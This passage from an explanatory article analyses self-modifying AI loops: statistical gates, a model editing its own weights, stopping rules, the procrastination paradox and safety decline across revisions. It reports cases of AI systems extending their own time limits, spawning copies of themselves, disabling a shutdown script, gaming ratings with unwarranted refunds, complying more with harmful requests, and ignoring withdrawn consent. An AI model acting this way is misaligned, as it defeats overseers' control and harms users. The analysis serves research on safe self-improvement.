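*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The loop may choose a candidate by any method, but it then freezes the candidate and compares it with the current version on fresh data. It adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough.

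A self-revising loop may run many such tests, which makes a mistake more likely. If it tests 40 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, it has an 87% chance of accepting at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the total risk. If the limit is 5%, the first test may have an error rate of 0.05/(1 × 2) = 2.5%, the second 0.05/(2 × 3) = 0.83%, the third 0.05/(3 × 4) = 0.42%, and so on. However many tests there are, these rates never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%. A test uses up its share of the 5% even if the change fails.

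This is consistent with the result about random gates. When programs may run for any length of time, that result rules out a gate that is usually right about both good and bad changes. Wu and colleagues limit only one kind of error, on a score the system can measure, and they do not guarantee that the loop will accept any change.

Later tests need more data because they must meet a stricter standard. Suppose a change raises accuracy by 2 percentage points and the designer wants a 90% chance of accepting it. Under one of their formulas, about 59,000 test cases are enough if this is the first test, and about 92,000 if it is the tenth. A better statistical method might need fewer.

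The researchers tried the method on a program that calculates areas under curves and can change how finely it divides them. The table shows the results of 2,000 runs with each rule. The success rate is the share of 36 areas that the final version calculated to within 0.001 of the correct answer.

| Rule for accepting a change | Runs that accepted a change with no benefit | Final success rate | Test cases per run |
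|---|---|---|---|
| Eight quick tests | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Full test, 5% risk for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Full test, 5% risk for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The full tests prevented bad changes but cost eight to nine times as much. Limiting the risk for the whole run brought no further benefit here. In simulations with noisier evidence, that limit reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the changes it kept out were useless rather than harmful, and the loop also rejected more good changes and ended with a lower score.

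In a small test on a real learning system, the loop trained an image classifier and proposed lower learning rates. Its first candidate was 11.7 points more accurate than the current version on the images used to choose it, and 11.9 points more accurate on fresh draws from a separate set. The loop adopted it and continued training from it. The second candidate was 0.43 points better on the first set but very slightly worse on the fresh draws, so the loop detected the selection error and rejected the candidate. Two decisions are too few to show how often the method makes mistakes.

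The method does not show whether a new gate is better than the old one. The evaluator, the test data and the record of remaining risk must stay out of the candidates' reach, and a change to any of them needs a separate justification. Wu and colleagues also prove that if each test can provide only a limited amount of evidence, a loop that divides up its risk in this way will, with probability 1, accept only finitely many changes, because the standard eventually becomes too strict for even a real improvement to pass.

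### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues tested whether a language model can judge changes to itself. They gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and access to its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model wrote code to change the weights, and could run itself up to 20 times to compare its answers with and without a change. They blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out each edit by reasoning.

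Under the first protocol, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit. In one session, it found that 80.5% of its answers ran out of space before they were finished, although 96% of the finished ones were correct. It compared its internal activity for finished and unfinished answers and slightly weakened one pattern that distinguished them. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6% in its own tests on 39 practice problems, but only from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 new problems with eight answers to each.

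Two things may explain the gap. The model's own tests had a much lower limit on answer length, so an edit that helped it finish sooner had more effect there. The model had also used the practice problems to find the edit, so its tests were likely to overstate the benefit.

A smaller version of Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, was much worse at evaluating its own edits. It tested them only on problems that it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy. It then submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

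The second protocol added an outside check. Before the model could submit an edit, the researchers' software tested it on 256 practice problems that the model had not been able to read or use. The model saw the result and then chose whether to submit the edit. In three of the eight sessions, the model rejected all its edits before this check. The table shows the other five.

| Session | Change in the outside check (points) | Model's decision | Change on the 490 new problems (points) |
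|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | Submits | +0.5 |
| 2 | +6.6 | Submits | +4.0 |
| 5 | +0.2 | Withdraws | Not measured |
| 6 | +0.2 | Withdraws | Not measured |
| 8 | +2.5 | Submits | +6.6 |

The gain in session 1 could be due to chance, but the gains in sessions 2 and 8 are too large for that. The outside check was a poor guide to the size of the gains, since it gave the same result for sessions 1 and 8. It had a large margin of error and, like the model's own tests, used short answers.

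The best gain under the second protocol was 6.6 points, compared with 1.1 under the first, but the outside check may not explain the difference. The second protocol also let the model compare up to four edits side by side, and included instructions to test the parts of an edit separately and keep only those that helped. The model worked in a sealed workspace, and sessions lasted 3 hours instead of 2.5, although each run could produce fewer answers. The 6.6-point gain was also the best of eight sessions, while the first protocol had only two full sessions with this model, one of which ended in a withdrawal.

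To measure the check's effect, researchers would have to change only the check and also evaluate the withdrawn edits. Fan and colleagues did not evaluate those edits, so it is unclear whether the check prevented any harm. The model could also have submitted an edit that did badly on the check, so the check was not a strict gate.

A loop may accept a poor revision even when its test is correct. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote part of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with random noise, and the copy then solved none of 200 new problems. The model examined the copy's weights, identified the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also capped values in 19 undamaged matrices. The repaired copy solved 33% of the problems, so the model's tests were correct in showing an improvement. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised this to 55%, close to the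 original model's 58.5%. The model's tests compared its repair only with the damaged copy, whereas a Gödel machine would also have had to account for what it might find by searching further.

Every session started from the original weights, so no edited model went on to edit itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an automated news report, notes that the gains do not build on each other. The report had found no independent replication by 26 November 2026.

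## What goes wrong when a loop can change its stopping rule?

A loop that tests every revision correctly may still stop at the wrong time. If it can change its stopping rule during the run, it may stop when the result happens to look good. It may also keep postponing the stop, like a timetable program that raises its limit on rejected swaps whenever it gets close to that limit.

### Stopping when the result looks good

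Suppose a loop compares a revised program with the current one on fresh tasks, and the two are equally good. The loop plans to run 100 tasks and then apply a significance test with a 5% threshold, which has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. The result falls just short of the threshold, so the loop changes its plan, runs 100 more tasks and tests all 200. If that result also falls short, it tests again at 300, and it stops as soon as a test finds a difference.

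The loop continues only after an unwelcome result and keeps any welcome one, so every extra look at the data is another chance of a false positive. Each extension still looks sensible, because more data usually makes a result more reliable. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how quickly the risk of a false positive grows with each look. The table compares the risk for equally spaced looks with the risk if every look used entirely new data.

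| Looks at the data | Risk of a false positive | Risk with new data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | Almost 100% |

*Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, explains that the looks are not independent because each test includes the data from earlier ones. The risk therefore grows more slowly than in the last column, but it never stops growing. The lead needed for significance after *n* tasks is proportional to √*n*, and lucky runs occasionally exceed it, however large *n* becomes. A loop that can extend its test without limit will eventually get a significant result for a useless revision.

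If we freeze the plan at 100 tasks, the risk returns to 5%. An ordinary loop with the fixed rule "test after every 100 tasks until you find a difference" has the same inflated risk, which rules out sense (a). The failure is in sense (b), because the 5% guarantee applied only to the original plan, which the loop changed.

### Tests that allow any stopping time

One remedy is to plan several looks and use a stricter threshold at each. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the total risk of a false positive at 5%. He also stressed that researchers should specify the number and timing of the looks in advance. If a loop adds an eleventh look after ten disappointing ones, the 5% limit is no longer guaranteed.

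An *anytime-valid* test keeps its guarantee no matter how often the loop checks the results or when it stops. In one such test, the loop bets pretend money on the result of each task, starting with 1 unit. Before each task, it stakes a fifth of its money on the revised program doing better than the current one. A win multiplies its money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. The loop accepts the revision if its money ever reaches 20 units.

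If the programs are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average amount of money stays at 1 unit. Let *p* be the chance of ever reaching 20 units. A loop that stops when it reaches 20 units has, on average, at least 20 × *p* units. This average cannot exceed 1, so *p* is at most 1/20, or 5%, no matter how many tasks the loop runs.

If the revised program wins 60% of tasks, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 150 tasks. If it wins only 55%, the money hardly grows with this stake, and a stake of one tenth would need about 600 tasks to reach 20 units. A badly chosen stake can therefore make the loop miss real improvements, but it does not increase the risk of a false positive. The loop may change its stake as it learns, provided it sets the stake for each task before seeing that task's result.

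The designer still has to fix what the loop compares, how much money it needs, and the rule that every result counts. If the loop can start again with 1 unit after a losing run, ten attempts could raise the risk to about 40%. The loop must also be unable to pick tasks that favour the revised program. It can therefore safely control when this test stops only if it cannot edit the record of its bets.

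Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, instead require a result to be significant at several looks, which permits a less strict threshold at each one. For example, if ten looks each have a 2.5% risk of a false positive, a run averages 0.25 false positives, so five or more can occur in at most 5% of runs. By the same calculation, a rule that needs only one significant look would need a 0.5% threshold at each look. Bax and colleagues also apply their method to tests with no planned end.

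### The button that nobody presses

The opposite error is never stopping. In its purest form, the *procrastination paradox*, an agent can finish its task at any moment but never does. Yudkowsky wrote about it in 2013, and *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains it using the example of a button.

The agent's goal is that it or a later version of itself presses the button, and it doesn't matter when. At each step, the agent can press or wait. If it waits, its successor faces the same choice with the same code. The agent presses by default, and it waits only if it can prove that waiting is at least as good. It reasons as follows:

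1. If I wait now, my successor will either press the button or wait.
2. If my successor presses, the goal is met.
3. If my successor waits, it must have proved that a later version will press, because the code allows waiting only with such a proof.
4. My successor uses the same proof system as I do, so whatever it proves is true.
5. The goal is therefore met in both cases, and waiting is as good as pressing.

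So the agent waits. Its successor and every later version go through the same five steps and wait too, so none of them ever presses the button. If meeting the goal is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, the agent would have earned 1 by following the default. It was supposed to depart from the default only when doing so would lose no value, but it earns 0.

The mistake is in step 4. By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system cannot prove that its own proofs are always right. If the designer adds this claim as an axiom, the system becomes inconsistent and can prove anything, including that waiting is fine. Without the axiom, the agent cannot get past step 3, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle, which prevents an agent from approving harmless rewrites, also prevents it from concluding here that waiting is fine. A remedy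 for the obstacle must therefore avoid bringing back the paradox.

Giving each successor a different proof system does not necessarily help. Yudkowsky's note reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite series of systems in which each proves that the next one is right. Even if such systems are consistent, they hold only in "nonstandard" versions of arithmetic, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary number. In the button example, the agent may prove that a later version presses at some step, although no version presses at any step one could count to. This never leads to a contradiction, because however long the agents have waited, a later one might still press.

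Replacing proofs with probabilities does not by itself solve the problem either. Fallenstein and Soares report that the probabilistic system of Christiano and colleagues, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, suffers from the paradox in almost the same form.

### Ways to get the button pressed

The simplest repair is to give each successor a weaker proof system, which also gets round the Löbian obstacle for a limited number of rewrites. Agents can then put off pressing the button only so many times, because the last agent cannot trust a successor and so presses it itself.

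A countdown can begin before its length is chosen. A comment on the forum post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* describes a more powerful system that can express goals such as "do this eventually, but take a while before choosing a deadline". For example, an agent might have five steps to name a deadline, and then as many steps as it named. The wait always ends, but nobody can know its length beforehand. The comment adds that some goals remain difficult to express, for reasons closely related to the paradox.

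Another repair limits what the agents trust each other about. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* constructs an endless series of proof systems that prove only true statements. Each system adds one axiom to basic arithmetic. For system *n*, the axiom states that system *n* + 1 is consistent unless the number *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard foundation of mathematics. System *n* can check *n* mechanically and conclude that the next system is consistent. Basic arithmetic cannot establish this for all the systems at once. If it could, an argument like Löb's would show that they are inconsistent.

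An agent that knows its successor is consistent can trust the successor's proofs that goals such as "never destroy the world" are met. If such a proof were wrong, the world would be destroyed at some particular time. The successor's proof system could then also prove the destruction by calculating events up to that time, so it would be inconsistent. This reasoning fails for "a later version presses the button", because no calculation up to a particular time can show that this is false. Fallenstein's agents can therefore approve any number of rewrites when their goal is to prevent something, but not when it is to do something eventually.

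A designer can also make pressing the button worth less the longer the agent waits. If it loses a tenth of its value with each step, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent cannot prove that waiting is as good. Fallenstein and Soares sketch how this kind of discounting could be combined with the endless series of systems. A small doubt has a similar effect. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that no later version will press the button, waiting is worth 0.99, so it presses now. But discounting changes the goal, and doubt helps only if the agent cannot rule it out by reasoning.

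Some more recent theory excludes the problem by assumption. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove that certain agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. They define what a self-modifying policy does as its behaviour after all its modifications have taken effect. To ensure that this behaviour is defined, they assume that the available actions cannot form an endless loop of self-modifications.

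### How this differs from an ordinary endless run

More time cannot help a timetable program that searches forever because no timetable meets its target, but the button agent could complete its task with one action at any step. Each button agent also has what looks like a valid proof that the task will be done, an assurance that an ordinary endless search lacks.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an endless delay that does not depend on trust in a successor. An agent has a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step, but the agent loses a fixed amount of utility per step to maintain it. Suppose the reservoir holds 10 units and maintenance uses 1 unit per step. Emptying it now yields 10, waiting one step yields 20 − 1 = 19, and waiting two steps yields 40 − 2 = 38. Waiting one more step always yields more, so an agent that assumes it has unlimited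 time never empties the reservoir and keeps losing 1 unit per step. This is the baseline failure, which occurs because the achievable utility has no maximum. The button agent, by contrast, gains nothing by waiting and waits only because it trusts its successor.

The failure disappears if we freeze the stopping rule at "press at the first step". An ordinary program with the fixed rule "always wait" would also never press the button, so this is not a failure in sense (a). It is a failure in sense (b), because the agent loses the guarantee of doing at least as well as its default. It is also a failure in sense (c), because anyone who reads the agent's log finds a proof at every step that all is well.

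No real machine can wait for ever, so the paradox is mainly a warning about how an agent justifies delay. A designer can limit the damage with a deadline that the agent knows about and cannot change. The deadline can still allow extensions. If a loop starts with 10 hours and each extension is at most half as long as the previous period, the total stays below 20 hours however many extensions it adds, provided the loop cannot edit the halving rule.

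### Programs that changed their own limits

Working systems that don't rely on proofs have tried to change their own limits. In August 2024, Sakana AI described the AI Scientist, a system in which a language model proposes machine-learning experiments, edits the code that runs them and writes up the results. When some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept launching new copies of itself until someone intervened.

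The system may have tried to extend the limit because changing one number is much easier than speeding up an experiment that ran out of time, without any wish to keep running. But a time limit guarantees that experiments will finish by a certain time only if they cannot change it. Sakana suggested running the system in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what its code can do.

Palisade Research reported a related case in 2025. OpenAI's o3 was working through a series of mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before o3 had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The shutdown conflicted with the instruction to solve the problems, so disabling the script may have been a way of completing the task here too.

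### Agents that got worse as they went on

Even a loop that stays within its limit may do worse if it uses all the time allowed. Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, studied this at Massachusetts General Hospital with Pythia, a system that rewrites prompts. A prompt is the written instructions that a language model (here Llama 3.1 70B) follows to decide whether a clinical note mentions a symptom.

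The researchers used 400 clinician-labelled notes, 200 to develop the prompts and 200 to validate them. The first prompt contained only the name of the symptom. In each round, the model classified the development notes, and Pythia measured the model's sensitivity (the share of real cases it found) and specificity (the share of other notes it correctly ruled out). If one of these was too low, Pythia's agents explained the errors behind it and rewrote the prompt to avoid them. If both were too low, they worked on sensitivity first. A run could end early if both measures reached their thresholds. Otherwise, it ended after seven rounds. Pythia could not change this rule, so it is an ordinary search, but the study shows what can happen when such a loop continues.

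The results were least stable for brain fog, a symptom of long COVID that appeared in only 3% of notes. When Pythia revised the prompt to reduce false alarms, the prompt became so strict that the model missed real cases, and correcting this made the results unstable again. Sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1 and 0. In rounds 3 and 6, the model found no cases, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97% because nearly all the notes were negative.

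Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. A "guiding agent" monitored the run and prompted Pythia to try another direction whenever a round brought no improvement. After all seven rounds, a "selector agent" chose the prompt that scored best on the development notes. The table gives F1 scores on the validation notes. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of flagged notes that are real cases, and ranges from 0 to 1.

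| Symptom (share of notes) | Round 1 | Round 7 | Guiding agent | Selector agent | Best round in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog (3%) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain (12%) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath (23%) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The last round was worse than the first for all three symptoms. The selector outperformed the guiding agent on two symptoms and matched it on the third. For brain fog, the guiding agent's best prompt scored 0.47 on the development notes but 0 on the validation notes, so it had overfitted. Cagan and colleagues suggest that active intervention gives a system more ways to overfit.

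The selector chose round 1 every time, so stopping after one round would have given the same results. The selector's method, choosing the prompt that scores best on the development notes, is also the last step of Pythia's standard procedure as the paper describes it. The round 7 scores therefore show what happens if a loop simply returns its latest version.

The brain fog results depend on very few cases. A comparison method that searched for a list of medical terms flagged every validation note and scored 0.058, the expected F1 for six real cases among 200 notes. With so few, finding one more case raises sensitivity by 17 percentage points. The 0.44 in the last column probably overstates what a better selector could achieve, because the researchers used the validation scores to identify that round. F1 fell by 45% for shortness of breath and only 17% for chest pain, which does not fit their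 description of the decline as more severe for rarer symptoms.

In its own summary, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the Massachusetts General Hospital group advises letting such a process run and picking the best outcome instead of trying to steer it. The group also writes there that the guiding agent made the swings larger, although according to the paper they became smaller on the development notes.

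Steering worked better in *SelfOp* (2026), which describes a loop that improves the written guidance of a security agent. The agent's validation score peaked at 50% at step 6, then fell to the low 40s because the loop kept adding overlapping files and repeating existing advice. Once the loop had to label each proposed improvement as either a gap in the guidance or something already covered, the score rose to 62.5% at step 11, and the agent reached 51% on separate test tasks. Stopping at step 6 would have avoided the decline but missed the later gains.

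*Improving the Improver* (2026) also proposes active control, for agents that work with medical reports and scans. Its loop considers current errors, evidence from earlier trials and the likely risks of a change. An independent judge then decides whether to adopt the change. The loop keeps evidence from both rejected and successful trials.

It is hard to judge from a loop's own edits when it should stop. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), a language model revised its way of working over 20 rounds. Performance sometimes dropped sharply after strong rounds, and the size of an edit was a poor guide to how much performance changed. A loop that stops once its edits become small may therefore stop just after a small edit that seriously harmed performance.

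## Do small errors grow when each version chooses the next?

Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent makes only harmless changes to itself if it judges the future by its current utility function. But real agents make mistakes, and if an agent picks a slightly worse successor, which then does the same, the small losses might add up to a large one.

### Four imperfect agents

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak calculated how much utility an agent can lose through four kinds of imperfection. They used Everitt and colleagues' model of an agent that chooses its own next policy. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and at most 1 unit of utility per step, the agent's total discounted utility can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

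Each of their agents has one flaw:

- The *ε-optimiser* knows everything it needs to know, but may choose a plan worth up to ε less than the best one.
- The *misaligned* agent chooses perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- The *ignorant* agent chooses perfectly, but its probabilities for what it will observe next are wrong by up to ε.
- The *impatient* agent chooses perfectly, but its discount factor γ is lower than the correct one, γ*.

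The table shows how much future value each agent may lose, counted from step *t*. The examples use ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. For the impatient agent, the correct discount factor is 0.95, so the best possible future is worth 20 instead of 10.

| Agent | Greatest loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser | The smaller of ε/γ^(*t*−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
| Misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
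| Ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Impatient | About (2γ*^*h* − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γ halves a reward's value in *h* steps | 8.5 |

For example, a misaligned agent might estimate that two actions are both worth 0.99 per step when they are really worth 1 and 0.98. It may then always choose the worse one, losing 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in total.

An ignorant agent might operate a machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks. Careful handling never breaks it, while careless handling breaks it 2% of the time. If the agent believes the risk is 1% either way, it may handle the machine carelessly, which reduces the value of its future from 10 to about 8.5.

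An impatient agent might have to choose either a reward of 1 at each of the next seven steps and nothing later, or nothing for seven steps and a reward of 1 at every step after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values these options at 5.2 and 4.8, so it takes the early rewards. With the correct factor of 0.95, the options are worth 6.0 and 14.0.

Only the ε-optimiser's possible loss depends on the step. The other three agents may start with much larger losses, but self-modification does not increase them. Each picks a successor that is optimal by its own slightly wrong standard, so later versions have the same flaw as the first and no new ones.

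### How a loss of 0.01 becomes a loss of 10

An ε-optimiser can choose a successor that will do great harm later, because discounting makes this harm look small at the start. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step by working and nothing by idling. Each of its first 66 versions works and then hands over to the next, but the 67th and all later versions idle.

Discounted to step 1, the reward lost to idling is 0.9^66 × 10, or slightly less than 0.01. The first version's plan is therefore within 0.01 of the best, as the definition requires, even though the agent earns nothing from step 67 onward.

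| Step | Upper limit on the loss | This agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0096 |
| 22 | 0.091 | 0.087 |
| 44 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 67 | 10 | 10 |

The agent works perfectly for 66 steps and then stops, rather than getting gradually worse. The exponential deterioration that Tětek and colleagues describe is in the loss, which grows like a debt with interest because a loss of 0.01 now is equivalent to a larger loss later. It grows faster with heavier discounting. An error of 0.01 can lead to a total loss by step 9 if γ is 0.5, but not until step 918 if γ is 0.99.

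The limit applies to the average loss over everything the agent might observe, so the loss can be much larger in unlucky cases. For example, the successor might idle forever if a warning light comes on at the first step, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Measured from step 1, the loss would be 9 if the light came on, but only 0.009 on average, so a 0.01-optimiser could choose this successor.

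By contrast, an agent that cannot modify itself and stays within 0.01 of the best plan in every situation never loses more than 0.01 from any step onwards. A self-modifying agent lacks this guarantee because only its first version has to meet the standard. Tětek and colleagues also show that restoring the first version loses at most ε in any situation where that version still meets the standard, and may gain far more. In the example, freezing the policy at the first version keeps the agent working forever.

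This is a failure in sense (b), the loss of a guarantee, but not in sense (a), because an ordinary program with a fixed schedule of working for 66 steps and then idling would earn exactly the same rewards.

Whether the loss matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designer also cares very little about step 67, the plan is almost perfect. But designers often use discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they may care about step 67 as much as step 1.

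The result also doesn't establish how likely such a plan is. Tětek and colleagues studied the worst case because they wanted to know what a designer can guarantee, and they stress that not every such agent will do this badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. They leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

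### When the score rises and the result gets worse

An evaluator with a time limit can also overlook a loss. It can reliably find changes that improve the time-limited score, but Proposition 2 of *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that a series of such changes can make a program worse at every step.

Suppose a program has six tasks, and the gate allows 60 seconds for each and counts how many it solves. The true score is the number it would solve with unlimited time.

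| Version | Solves within 60 seconds | Solves, but more slowly | Gets wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Tasks 1–6 | None | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | Task 1 | Tasks 2–5 | Task 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | Tasks 1–2 | Tasks 3–4 | Tasks 5–6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Tasks 1–3 | None | Tasks 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

Each new version speeds up one task and stops solving another. The measured score reflects the gain but not the loss, because the previous version solved the lost task too slowly to get credit for it. The gate accepts all three changes because each one improves the measured score.

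This drift can happen in ordinary search. None of the versions refers to the gate or to itself, and the target, evaluator, search policy and stopping rule can stay fixed. The loop would make the same mistake in a single step if it compared version 3 directly with version 0. The drift is a Goodhart failure caused by the time limit, and the baseline failures already include it.

The drift is also limited. Any task solved within 60 seconds counts towards the true score too, so the measured score can never exceed the true one. Once both reach 3, the measured score can rise only if the true score also rises. This limit would not hold if the evaluator gave credit for wrong answers.

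*The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends keeping the short time limit for everyday checks and occasionally retesting with a longer one. If the slow answers take two minutes, a retest with a three-minute limit gives the four versions scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3. The loop can then return to version 0 if it has kept a copy.

Retesting can be slow. Checking one version takes at most 6 minutes with the 60-second limit, but up to an hour if each task may take 10 minutes. One long retest for every ten ordinary checks could therefore double the total time. A retest also reveals only losses that show up within its own time limit. We don't yet know how fast the true score could fall if whatever proposes the changes adapted to the retesting schedule.

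### Agents that became less safe as they learned

These results show what could happen, but not how often it does. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents became less safe as they improved at ordinary tasks.

In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without these strategies in its prompt. In another experiment, a search program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving the steps a different model used to solve coding tasks.

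| What changed | Refused, before | Refused, after | Harmful requests carried out, before | Harmful requests carried out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Series of steps | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

With the stored strategies, the coding agent neither refused nor succeeded in a quarter of cases. The researchers compared this only with having no strategies, so it is unclear whether strategies the agent wrote itself are especially harmful, and coding advice from someone else might have had the same effect. When the researchers told the agent to treat its strategies as reference material and decide for itself, refusals rose to 66.9% and it carried out 13.1% of the requests.

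AFlow's final design made three attempts at each task and then chose or combined them. This last step sometimes selected a more detailed answer, which could be the more harmful one if the request was harmful. AFlow is an ordinary search because its search method and score were fixed. The score measured success at coding but not safety, so nothing in the search favoured designs that preserved safety.

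Shao and colleagues also found that safety can decline at different speeds. They trained two models on coding tasks that the models made up themselves, tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps, and saw safety decline gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one self-trained model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

In contrast, a simulated customer-service agent that remembered past cases stayed safe until round 60 of a 100-round test, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before the decline, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions at each point, so the exact timing may be partly due to chance.

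The researchers also gave seven leading models 40 invented case histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent had often earned good feedback by reassuring people, and it then advised someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the organisation in 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no case histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories, this shows how models respond to misleading experience, not how often they would collect it.

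An error can also cause more harm when an agent reuses its earlier work. One agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data, then later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify patients. Across 25 pairs of tasks in which the agent could reuse a tool from the first task in the second, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average.

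Shao and colleagues' formal model of all these systems uses a fixed function to turn each version and its experience into the next version. The results are therefore good evidence that repeated updating can damage an unmeasured quality, but weaker evidence about loops that revise their own method of updating.

### Failures that persist

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the *Hyperagents* team, used more closely matched comparisons to study why failures last. Their loop improves small programs that must check for permission before they act, such as by asking a user before publishing something. The first program is correct but makes more checks than necessary. In each of 12 generations, a language model writes two new versions, and the loop chooses among the versions that pass its tests, preferring those that use fewer resources.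 A separate log records every action, so a program cannot pass by refusing to do anything.

Programs most often saved money by reusing an earlier permission instead of asking again. In one recorded case, a user withdrew consent after two of four requests to publish, but the program carried out all four. When the loop edited the current program to make it cheaper, 60 of the 61 edits that turned a safe consent program into an unsafe one also reduced its cost. As in the example with six tasks, the loop accepted a measured gain along with a loss it could not measure.

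The table compares four ways of running the loop. The first two use only half of the test categories for three generations and all of them afterwards.

| Method | Unsafe at the end, consent tasks (of 72) | Fully correct at the end, all tasks (of 288) | Average cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always edit the current program | 48 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Always edit the first program | 7 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Use all the tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |
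| Return to an earlier program that passes if the current one fails | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |

The first two methods produced failures about equally often. In the consent tasks, 61 of 72 runs were unsafe at some point when the loop edited the current program, and 63 of 72 when it edited the first program. They differed at the end because failures lasted longer when each version was the starting point for the next.

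A follow-up study of 198 runs shows why the failures lasted. Once the loop was using all the tests, 346 generations had an unsafe program, and in every one the current program and both new versions failed. The loop kept the current program when nothing passed, so the same unsafe code stayed in use, and the failures persisted without growing. Of the 346 generations, 345 came from runs in which Qwen3 Coder wrote the new versions.

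Zhang and colleagues gave the loop six generations to repair 42 programs that had already failed, in order to separate the cause of a failure from the chance of repairing it. When the original three models edited the failed code, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with one when they edited the first, correct program. Two stronger models repaired nearly all the programs either way, so a bad starting point matters less if the model is good. Restoring the first program whenever every version failed kept the loop safe throughout, including during repairs.

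Out-of-date scores can also keep a failure going. In 48 runs, the researchers changed the rules partway through, for instance so that a permission could lapse when someone further up the chain lost theirs. In 22 of these runs, the loop kept selecting an unsafe program until round 100 because that program had scored well under the old rules. The archive in each of those 22 runs also contained a correct program. Retesting the archives under the new rules led to a correct choice in all 48 runs, but six of the chosen programs still failed on new combinations of events.

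If a rule change makes even the first program unsafe, the loop may have no safe program to go back to. In 24 runs testing this case, the loop paused until it had a program that passed. It resumed after one generation in 23 runs and after two in the other.

The savings in the table do not account for the resources used in testing. If a program does only one batch of work before the next revision, testing uses more resources than the revision saves. With 100 batches, the last two methods reduced total resource use, including testing, by about 35% to 37%.

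These loops are ordinary searches too, because the editing model and the rules for choosing programs stayed fixed. The study also assumes that the first program is correct and that the tests are right about the cases they cover. Its results did not clearly carry over to customer-service conversations, where there was no sign that repeated revision made agents more likely to propose unauthorised actions. When a customer withdrew permission, agents proposed such an action in 63 of 672 trials before revision and in 57 of 672 after six generations.

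### Undoing revisions that did not pay off

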